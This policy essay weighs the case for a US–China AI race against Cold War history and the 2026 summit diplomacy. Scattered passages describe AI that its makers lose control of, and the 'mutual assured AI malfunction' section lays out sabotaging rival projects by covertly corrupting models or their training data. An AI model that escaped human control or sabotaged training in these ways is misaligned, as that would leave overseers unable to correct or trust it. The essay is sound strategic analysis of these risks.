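Many of the Americans who want to race China in AI think the United States is already ahead. "We're leading China in AI," President Donald Trump said in September 2026, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*, and he wanted to keep that lead because "whoever wins AI wins". 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the lead at only six to nine months and concluded that every month counts. An accurate count of Soviet missiles could end the fear of a missile gap, but people who fear losing a lead can accept that they are ahead and stay just as afraid.

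Few of them set the argument out in full, but it comes down to four claims:

1. A hostile government may be the first to build a technology that gives it a decisive advantage.
2. When the United States won such contests in the past, it did so by starting early and concentrating money and talent on one goal.
3. Losing would cost far more than a sprint that turned out to be unnecessary, so a government should sprint even if the danger is unlikely.
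4. A country with a comfortable lead can afford to slow down and make AI safe, and a country in a close race can't.

Only the claim about past victories needs history to support it. The other three are about the present and the future, so someone who had never heard of Sputnik could believe them.

### Why a lead might be decisive

In June 2026, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he had warned of "no day after tomorrow" if China won, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). Neither phrase explains how a lead in software would do so much damage.

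Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. If that continues, a small lead could grow instead of shrinking. He agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger", because developers linked to the Chinese Communist Party might lose control of their AI, or might keep control and use it to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

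In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) quotes that passage and objects that it skips most of the steps. A country can lead in cyberattacks and trail in robotics. Drones also need minerals, factories, trained units and supply lines, and a better model provides none of these by itself. Bauschard would count a lead as dangerous only if it let one side do something specific, at scale and for long enough to matter, that the other could not counter. That standard is reasonable, and under it Amodei's case depends heavily on how far AI can speed up research and manufacturing as well as software.

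Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also wants America to stay ahead. In an August 2026 essay, he called AI perhaps the most competitive industry in history and said that rivals absorb each other's breakthroughs within months, according to Open Magazine's *Zuckerberg Warns China Could Overtake US in AI Race, Urges Faster Buildout*. He concludes that even a small lead is valuable. But if rivals can copy every advance that quickly, a permanent lead seems unlikely, and a temporary lead in a competitive industry is a much smaller danger than the one Bessent describes.

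The most detailed case for a decisive lead is *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected companies to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do nearly all mental work at least as well as people) by about 2027. Automated researchers would then quickly produce superintelligence, an AI far better than people at such work, and fit decades of military research into a few years. He compared the result to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition destroyed Iraq's army, one of the world's largest, with very few losses of its own. He put the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years, and thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive.

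This comparison is better than most because it includes an estimate of how big a lead has to be and a reason a short one might be enough, but its history is open to challenge. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that technology alone does not explain the coalition's victory, because Iraqi units made basic mistakes, such as digging poor positions and posting too few sentries, that let the coalition use its better weapons to full effect. A more competent army with the same equipment might have done much better. China's armed forces, which have nuclear weapons, would be a very different opponent from Iraq's.

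### The unequal costs of error

In 1939 Leo Szilard was trying to persuade Enrico Fermi to take a chain reaction in uranium seriously. Fermi told a colleague, Isidor Rabi, that it was a remote possibility. When Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if we may die of it. Richard Rhodes tells the story in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), which AI researchers regard very highly, according to Wired.

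The case for racing China rests mostly on Rabi's point. Suppose that a sprint has a downside of size *C* whether or not it was needed, that losing the race has a downside of size *L*, and that sprinting lowers the chance of losing by *r*. Sprinting is worthwhile on average if *rL* is greater than *C*, or equivalently if *r* is greater than *C*/*L*. If losing is a hundred times as bad as a wasted sprint, a sprint that cuts the chance of losing by two percentage points is worthwhile. So its advocates don't have to show that China is close, or even that it is trying very hard.

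That makes the argument strong but also insensitive to evidence. If there is literally no day after tomorrow, *L* has no limit, and any reduction in the chance of losing justifies any sacrifice. A new estimate of China's chips or models would then change the decision only if it brought the chance of losing to zero. Government analysts could do perfect work and still have no effect on the decision, even if memories of an earlier race had misled no one.

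The arithmetic also leaves out any harm from a needless sprint other than wasted money. Suppose sprinting adds *a* to the chance of another disaster as bad as losing, such as a war or an AI that nobody can control. Sprinting is then worthwhile only if *r* is greater than *a* + *C*/*L*. If *L* is still a hundred times *C* and *a* is three percentage points, the sprint has to cut the chance of losing by more than four points. Making *L* larger no longer settles the matter, because it makes both disasters worse. The sprint is still worthwhile only if *r* is greater than *a*, and a government can't judge that without knowing how close its rival is and how the rival would react.

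Readers can draw different lessons from Rhodes's book. It can be read as showing that Szilard was right to be afraid early, but it also describes how the physicist Niels Bohr tried in 1944 to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was ready, to prevent an arms race. The book's popularity among AI researchers therefore shows that they think about the bomb a lot, but it is much weaker evidence of what they conclude from it.

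### The Manhattan Project as a model

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations in its annual report. The first was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The commission wanted long-term federal contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies. Jacob Helberg, a commission member, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

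Helberg was appealing to history in general. For the present, the report said the two countries were "neck and neck", and The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes that phrase. But the full sentence covers critical technologies as a group and adds that the leader differs from one technology to the next, so it is weak evidence about AGI.

The Manhattan Project took less than four years from Roosevelt's approval to the first test. This is good evidence that a rich government can greatly shorten the time it takes to build something, even though the project did not overtake Germany, which had already given up. The project is weaker evidence that concentrated effort usually works, because Japan's Fifth Generation project was also early, focused and well funded, but it developed the wrong kind of computer.

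The United States may not need a government project to match the Manhattan Project's scale of spending. At its peak, the project took a share of American GDP that would be roughly $120 billion in a $30 trillion economy. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* notes that American companies such as Google and Microsoft already spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. That spending is split among competing companies instead of directed by a single government programme. Aschenbrenner thought the government would have to take charge anyway, largely because private companies could not protect their secrets from China.

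Aschenbrenner again drew on the history of the bomb, recounting how Szilard got Fermi to keep quiet about measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. German physicists, relying on a faulty measurement of their own, turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Aschenbrenner took this as proof of how much a secret can matter. But the historian Mark Walker has found that the German army's experts knew purer graphite might work and thought it would cost too much, so the secret probably mattered less than the story suggests. The advice to guard AI models from theft can still be sound, because it rests on what Chinese intelligence can do today rather than on what happened in 1940.

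The Energy Department has its own reason to like the comparison, since several of its national laboratories began as parts of the Manhattan Project. In April 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the global race for AI dominance the next Manhattan Project and said that the United States would win it. That November Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, which it described as comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directed the department to connect its supercomputers and the government's scientific data and use them to train AI for research. This project is quite different from the one the commission had compared to the Manhattan Project. It is a plausible way to speed up science, but it is not a crash programme for a decisive weapon, and its merits don't depend on what China is doing.

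### Sputnik and the space race

People were comparing AI competition to the space race well before DeepSeek released R1. In 2017, after China announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS published a sponsored article in The Atlantic that described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The investor Marc Andreessen later called R1 AI's Sputnik moment, and Schumer repeated the phrase in the Senate.

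Other senators reacted to DeepSeek without invoking Sputnik. Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill that month to cut American AI off from China, arguing that money and data flowing to Chinese AI would be used against the United States. In May Ted Cruz opened a hearing on winning the AI race by recalling the American internet boom of the 1990s, which he credited to light regulation. He asked the government to keep out of the way, whereas Schumer had cited Sputnik in asking for public investment, so each senator drew on a past victory that matched what his party already tended to favour.

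The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was titled "Winning the Race", and its introduction said that America must win this race just as it had won the space race. But the government ran the moon landing itself, with a public budget and a single goal, whereas most of the plan dealt with removing regulations and speeding up permits for data centres and power plants. These measures fit better with the account in Feith (2026), testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that says talent, capital, energy, data and computing power will decide the contest. NIPP (2026), from a national security think tank, similarly describes a competition between industrial bases.

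Like Sputnik, R1 was a real achievement that showed a rival could do more than people had assumed. 80,000 Hours considers the conclusion that China had caught up only half right. Almost two years later, China's best models scored about as well on tests as American models had six and a half months earlier, and the United States had roughly 16 times as much computing power as China.

### A lead as time for safety

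Anthropic's case for staying ahead is mostly about chips. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity and that the critical period for AI would probably fall within those years, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Anthropic's paper on two scenarios for 2028 says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and that their main task is to avoid squandering it. Feith also argues that computing power is likely to be decisive and that China's best chips are falling further behind. These claims are much easier to check than a comparison to 1957, because they can be tested against factory output and chip performance.

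Amodei uses nuclear comparisons when he wants to persuade. At Davos in January, he likened selling advanced chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Digital Watch's *Amodei warns US AI chip exports to China risk national security*. But the historical example he uses in his September essay is an arms control negotiation, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, as Falcucci mentions in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*.

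Zuckerberg also argues from present conditions. He thinks America is ahead in chip design but behind in building power stations and data centres, and he says that countries like China bring more than a gigawatt of nuclear capacity online every other week. That figure can't be right, because it would mean at least 26 gigawatts a year, and all the reactors China had built in more than three decades totalled about 60 gigawatts at the end of 2025. China does add power much faster than the United States, mostly from solar, so his conclusion still holds, but he exaggerates a rival's strength, as the Air Force's analysts did.

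Zuckerberg and Amodei agree that China must not lead, but they draw opposite conclusions about speed. Zuckerberg says that any policy that delays American models by even a month could put American leadership at risk. He had a product to defend, because he published this alongside new Meta models that people can download and run on a laptop (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Amodei wants companies to slow down, but he argues that if American companies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pass them. Aschenbrenner made the same point in 2024, when he wrote that the difference between a two-year and a two-month lead could decide whether there was any margin for safety.

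But the lead is short. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, could greatly reduce the risk. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China only six or seven months behind, so under Amodei's own rule American companies could not take that long. He therefore wants to lengthen the lead by tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and by stopping distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

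ChinaTalk's article suggests that the constraint is looser than he assumes. Chinese companies save time and computing power by following close behind American ones, learning from their models and copying methods that have already worked. The article estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would have to wait for them too, and the gap might hardly change. The estimate can't be exact, since nobody has seen Chinese AI develop without American models to learn from. But it gives a specific reason to doubt Zuckerberg and Sacks's assumption that China gains a month for each month of American delay.

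### Whether racing creates the danger

The main objection is that trying to get ahead can provoke the hostility it is meant to guard against. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that Amodei never discusses the security dilemma, and that he makes a spiral more likely by stressing hostility towards China over cooperation. Bauschard, citing a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, adds that if Chinese leaders came to believe American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort before the advantage became permanent. People want to race because they expect the technology to be decisive, but the more decisive they say it will be, the more reason they give the losing side to act first.

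Chinese officials talk about the danger in similar terms. The day after Amodei published his essay, the security official Chen Yixin published one warning that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political system and critical infrastructure, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Given the timing, one essay probably did not cause the other, but the argument from unequal costs works equally well for Beijing, with *L* as an American lead.

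Amodei argues that the race does not depend on anyone's rhetoric. He told ChinaTalk in an earlier interview that AI has so much economic and military value that both sides will rationally keep developing it unless they see very strong evidence of danger. He called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct". In the earlier example's terms, he puts *p*, the chance that the other side will hold back, very low. A larger lead would let America slow down without having to trust China. He also argues that widening the lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate limits, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons.

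This reply answers the worry about accidents better than the worry about grievance. Export controls can lengthen a lead without making American companies work faster, so they need not add to the risk of an accident. They do add to the grievance. China's state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and China's foreign ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering. But in September, with the controls still in place, the White House and China took steps towards a hotline for AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomes these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Pressure and limited cooperation can evidently coexist, at least for a while.

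The Cold War gives less support to the idea that a bigger lead makes limits easier to negotiate. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it offered to put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks began in 1969, when the Soviets had nearly caught up in long-range missiles. Two cases can't prove a rule, but Amodei's own example suggests that limits are easier to negotiate between equals.

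There is also no agreement on how large America's lead must be before it can slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington this question, and none of them had a clear answer. Qian thinks the question is more psychological than technical, because people anxious about China keep finding another area, such as energy or robots, in which it seems to be winning. Trump has already rejected using the lead to slow down, calling efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake America. Amodei's November essay goes some way towards an answer by proposing speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, but it still rules out a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

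## Two arguments for restraint

Americans who oppose racing China do so for two different reasons. Some doubt that there is a race, and point out that the United States has raced before against rivals who weren't racing. Others think the race is real and dangerous, and that the Cold War shows how two hostile governments can limit one. The doubters mostly want better intelligence and less alarm, while the others want negotiations. A government could pursue both, but it would have much less to negotiate about if China isn't racing.

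### Whether the rival is running

Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl made the case for doubt in a 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Their main examples are the German atomic bomb and the missile gap. They argue that the sprints these fears prompted cost a lot of money and brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner. The Soviet Union could not have built its own bomb so quickly without spying on the Manhattan Project, and long-range missiles left presidents only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. They call a build-up that doesn't fit the dangers a state actually faces "suboptimal arming", a term from the political scientist Charles Glaser.

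The people who called for these sprints were often those most afraid of the weapons. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and tried to keep it secret because he saw that it could lead to weapons. He then pushed for an American bomb because he feared a German one, and in July 1945, after Germany's defeat, he organised a petition against using it on Japan without first offering terms. Daniel Ellsberg wrote a school essay against atomic bombs in 1944, and in the late 1950s joined RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. In his memoir he recalls working seventy-hour weeks there and not joining the generous pension plan because he didn't expect to live long enough to collect. Both men had good intentions and access to secrets but were still wrong, and Belfield and Ruhl warn today's AI experts that they could be wrong too.

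Belfield and Ruhl also write that Einstein and Szilard came to see their part in the bomb as the greatest mistake of their lives. According to the chemist Linus Pauling, Einstein did call signing the letter to Roosevelt a great mistake, but he added that the danger of a German bomb gave some justification for it.

Belfield and Ruhl chose examples of false alarms. Someone else could write the opposite article about the Soviet atomic test of 1949 and the Soviet biological weapons programme, both of which American officials underestimated. Belfield and Ruhl partly accept this, writing that some sprints were not mistaken and that some mistaken ones did little harm. So their examples can't show that the current fear of China is probably false.

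The examples much better support the narrower claim that a government should find out what its rival is doing before it sprints, and keep checking afterwards. The underestimates support this claim too, because better intelligence might have revealed the Soviet biological programme or the true size of the Soviet uranium supply, while a sprint would not have.

The argument from unequal costs can take this into account. A sprint is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of losing by more than *a* + *C*/*L*, where *a* is the added chance of some other disaster as bad as losing, and *C*/*L* is the cost of a sprint as a share of the cost of losing. But a sprint can prevent a defeat only if the rival is racing. Call the chance of that *q*, and suppose that a sprint would then cut the chance of losing by 20 percentage points. If *a* is three points and *C*/*L* is one point, the sprint is worthwhile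 only if *q* is above 20 percent. Lowering the estimate of *q* from 50 percent to 30 percent therefore doesn't change the decision, but lowering it from 30 percent to 10 percent reverses it.

Governments can't always get this information in time. Szilard had no way to learn the true state of the German project in 1939, and by the time American investigators did, the Manhattan Project was far advanced. A rival's progress in AI may be even harder to judge. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who points out that AI advances are fairly easy to fake, so a country could set off an expensive effort abroad just by pretending to have made one. Their article also gives American dominance in chips, research and talent as a reason not to panic, but this does little to reassure people who fear losing that lead.

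*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) treated talk of a race as a danger in itself, separate from any real race, because it could encourage people to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Its co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, concludes in his 2026 chapter "The most dangerous fiction" that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

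Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote this conclusion and largely share it. They find neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they see no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They don't think the United States has raced consistently either, since it let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But the United States has since tightened its limits on advanced chips, just before Trump and Xi Jinping met in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

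Knowing who makes a claim doesn't settle whether it is true. The Air Force stood to gain from claims of a missile gap, which were false. The refugee physicists who warned of a German atomic bomb had no such interest, yet Germany wasn't building one. Much of the lobbying for an AI race comes from technology companies, which is a good reason to check their claims independently but not to dismiss them unchecked.

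If there is no race yet, starting one is a choice, and Rendall and colleagues describe three ways it could go wrong. America could lose. The race could cause a war, because each side would fear a sudden shift in power and might act before it happened. Or the winner could lose control of its AI, since making AI safe takes time that racers don't have. They add that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start if it keeps hearing that a race is on. In that case, an American sprint would itself raise *q*.

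They also propose that rival governments share what they learn about keeping AI under control. This would be useful whether or not China is racing, because no government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a better lock did not make a Soviet warhead more powerful, whereas a better method of getting AI to do what its makers intend could also make the AI more useful to an army.

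### A race that rivals could limit

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Niall Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution and a biographer of Henry Kissinger, has no doubt that a race is under way. He sees one race among a handful of American companies and another between the United States and China. He compares the present to 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. His example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that found serious flaws in widely used software, including one in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. In June, he estimated that the United States would have such a model at least six months before China did.

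Ferguson mainly worries about what China might do in the meantime. He argues that its leaders can reasonably fear a crippling cyberattack, and that the risk grows the longer they wait. They might therefore move first against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC produces nearly all of the most advanced chips. They could start without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and daring the United States to resist. To avoid this, he wants AI companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, and the two governments to negotiate AI arms control and keep models as capable as Mythos from spreading.

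Ferguson and Rendall's group disagree less about the evidence than their conclusions suggest. Much of Ferguson's evidence is American: the White House's stated aim of global AI dominance, the Pentagon's plan for an "AI-first" force, and Anthropic's wish to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. He infers much of the Chinese side from how Beijing ought to feel about these aims, with some support from an article by the security official Chen Yixin. Rendall and colleagues also think Washington is promoting a race. The two papers differ mainly over what China is doing, and neither has much direct evidence about that.

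Ferguson also has to explain why China would accept limits now. He admits the Soviet Union was not ready to discuss them until it had caught up. He thinks China's position is different, because a country that is behind is vulnerable to attack and so needs an agreement more. But the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, when the United States offered it an agreement.

### The Baruch Plan

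In March 1946 the American government published a plan for the international control of atomic energy, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report after the officials who led the work. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote much of it. He and his colleagues thought inspectors alone could not stop countries from making bombs, because the same mines and plants could supply both bombs and peaceful reactors. So they proposed an international authority that would own or run every dangerous step, from mining uranium to making bomb material. No country could then legitimately run such a plant, so inspectors who found a country running one would know at once that it was cheating.

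President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no country would be able to veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and work out the controls separately. He also insisted on keeping the veto. In July, while the talks continued, the United States exploded two more atomic bombs in tests at Bikini Atoll. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect.

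One lesson people draw is about the order of concessions. Each government wanted the other to give something up first, and under the American plan only the United States would have known from experience how to build a bomb. If the United States now proposed to freeze AI at its present level, the offer could look much the same to Beijing. Another lesson is about enforcement. A treaty can't restrain a great power that can veto its own punishment, but without a veto that power has to trust a body its rivals may dominate.

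Perhaps no plan would have worked. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he may have wanted one whatever the terms. If so, the lesson is that a country far behind in a decisive technology tries to catch up before it negotiates, which would weaken Ferguson's argument. In their 2021 study of Baruch's plan, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology is frightening enough, but that the support can be tenuous and cynical. Some writers still want a version of the plan for AI, in which a single international project would do all the most advanced research. Rendall and colleagues expect it to face some of the same obstacles.

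Smaller agreements may be easier to reach. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting in Washington of more than 60 specialists in AI and nuclear weapons. They found the comparison between the two technologies useful but incomplete, and doubted that anyone could create a full AI counterpart to the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. They preferred to start with narrow rules and habits, such as refusing to give AI authority to launch nuclear weapons, agreeing on terms, and holding regular talks among experts. One panelist drew a different lesson from the Cold War, that slow human communication can help calm a crisis. This conflicts with the aims of armed forces that want AI to speed up decisions.

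In an essay in the same report, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment explains why the Nonproliferation Treaty is hard to copy. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to get them and accept inspections. In return, they gain access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. Panda thinks finding a similar bargain for AI will be a "tall task". Ferguson's plan to stop the spread of the most capable models needs such a bargain because it has to offer something to the countries that would go without them.

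Even the agreements that succeeded limited less than people may remember. The first strategic arms agreement, signed in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers but still let each side put several warheads on one missile, which both did.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Baruch found no penalty for cheating that both sides would accept. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes relying on threats instead. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They want America to compete hard in chips and drones, but they oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because China could watch it by satellite and would not wait for it to succeed.

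They call their alternative mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, or MAD, in which each nuclear power can still destroy the other after suffering an attack. MAIM is supposed to work as follows:

1. A state considers a project to build superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else.
2. It expects its rivals to find out by spying.
3. The rivals would feel threatened however the project turned out. If the state lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could impose its will on them.
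4. They would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished.
5. Knowing this, the state doesn't start.

The saboteurs would begin with the mildest methods. Hackers or insiders could quietly damage an AI model or its training data so that the model performed worse than its makers expected. If that failed, a government could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at it, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think defence is hopeless, because no one can protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and one built deep underground would take three to five times as long to finish, cost several hundred billion dollars, and still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders. They conclude that MAIM already describes the world and that governments only have to recognise it.

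They do think it needs maintenance. They want governments to make clear in advance which actions would bring which responses, to build large data centres far from cities, and to agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They also suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was breaking the rules.

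"Superintelligence Strategy" says that MAD restrained the nuclear arms race, but under MAD the two sides kept building until the world had more than 60,000 warheads in the 1980s. MAD plausibly restrained war instead. It deters governments from using weapons they already have, whereas MAIM has to deter them from building something. The closest precedents are therefore attempts to stop other countries' nuclear programmes, and these are not very encouraging. The United States seriously considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s but did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant, broke about a thousand centrifuges, and Iran replaced them.

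MAIM also needs much better detection than MAD does. Suppose that a state values winning at *V*, would lose *M* if saboteurs wrecked its project, and thinks that they would succeed with probability *d*. It should hold back only if *dM* is greater than (1 − *d*)*V*, which means that *d* must be above *V*/(*V* + *M*). If winning is worth nine times what the state would lose, its rivals have to be able to stop it more than nine times out of ten. Under MAD the punishment is the destruction of the country, so a much smaller chance is enough. Under MAIM it is usually the loss of a project, and the more decisive people expect superintelligence to be, the closer to certain the sabotage has to be. (Fear of losing control of the AI helps, because it makes winning worth less.)

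*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explicitly states the same condition, that such a regime is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying is easy, since at most AI companies a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or the messaging program Slack would be enough. That may be true now, but Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, leaving no giant data centre to watch or attack.

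Governments would also have to decide when to strike. Companies improve AI a little at a time and already use it to help build the next model. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this from AI research that runs without people, which they consider far more dangerous, but the first could gradually become the second, and two governments could easily disagree about when that had happened. They propose clarifying the steps of escalation beforehand and using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. This is sensible, but it would require much of the negotiation that MAIM was supposed to make unnecessary.

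Secrecy causes another problem. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends attacks that look like ordinary software faults, because these do little diplomatic damage. But a government that blames a failure on bad luck won't learn that its rival is willing to attack. The paper also calls for each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, which might be enough to deter rivals even if nobody ever admitted to a particular attack.

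The most serious danger is escalation between nuclear powers. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Writing later with Matthew Rendall, they found it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop apparently harmless research, though they noted that America had risked nuclear war over Cuba. A government might therefore ignore a rival's threat to attack, and then find that the rival had meant it. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states should develop more ways to carry out cyberattacks on AI projects, so that missiles are probably unnecessary. This works only while hackers can get in, and a model like Mythos that finds flaws in software can also help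 defenders repair them.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

At their meeting in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI (Tsinghua CISS, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). When Xi visited Washington in September, they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that officials had discussed out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by non-government groups before the summit, as reported in Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). Both dangers can arise without one government attacking the other, which probably makes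 them easier to discuss.

The announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). By contrast, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963, they specified the cable's route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and the hotline was working by the end of August.

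China and the United States also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But Trump told reporters that America was "not going to be putting on brakes", that it was at least a year ahead, and that it did not want to open up its technology. Before the summit he had said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi, by contrast, spoke of keeping AI development under human control.

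They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gave a vaguer account, in which Xi said that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent also said that America would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, and Trump used the trip to oppose global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

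If Bessent's account is right, this goes further than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is the kind of narrow rule the specialists in Washington had recommended. But governments can disagree about what counts as a major military action, and outsiders would find it very hard to check how much a person really decides when a weapon fires.

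These talks are closer to the hotline of 1963 than to the arms limits of 1972. Neither government announced a limit on its AI's capabilities, its use of computing power or the models its companies may release. Ferguson was right that China would discuss AI while it was behind, but China gives up little by talking about risks. The positions of 1946 have also partly reversed. The leading country then proposed strict controls, and the one behind refused them. In 2026, Xi asked for coordination on safety, without publicly proposing a specific limit, and Trump refused to slow down because America was ahead.

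## What Chinese officials and analysts remember

China entered the 2026 talks behind the United States in AI, and most of what its officials and analysts remember about technology is about being behind. Some conclude that China must catch up. Others conclude that it must stop depending on American technology, or avoid being drawn by Washington into a contest it can't afford. These conclusions often conflict. For example, an AI company that gives up American chips for worse Chinese ones becomes more self-reliant but catches up more slowly.

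### The century of humiliation

In the first Opium War, which began in 1839, Britain used steamships and guns that China could not match to force it to open its ports and give up Hong Kong. Other powers took concessions of their own over the following decades, and Japan invaded in the 1930s. The Communist Party calls the period from the Opium War to its own victory in 1949 the "century of humiliation". Chinese people sum up its lesson in the saying *luohou jiu yao aida*, usually translated as "the backward get beaten". *Aida* means taking a beating rather than losing a race, so the saying is about what strong countries do to weak ones. Stalin said much the same to Soviet factory managers in 1931, when he gave them ten years to catch up with the West.

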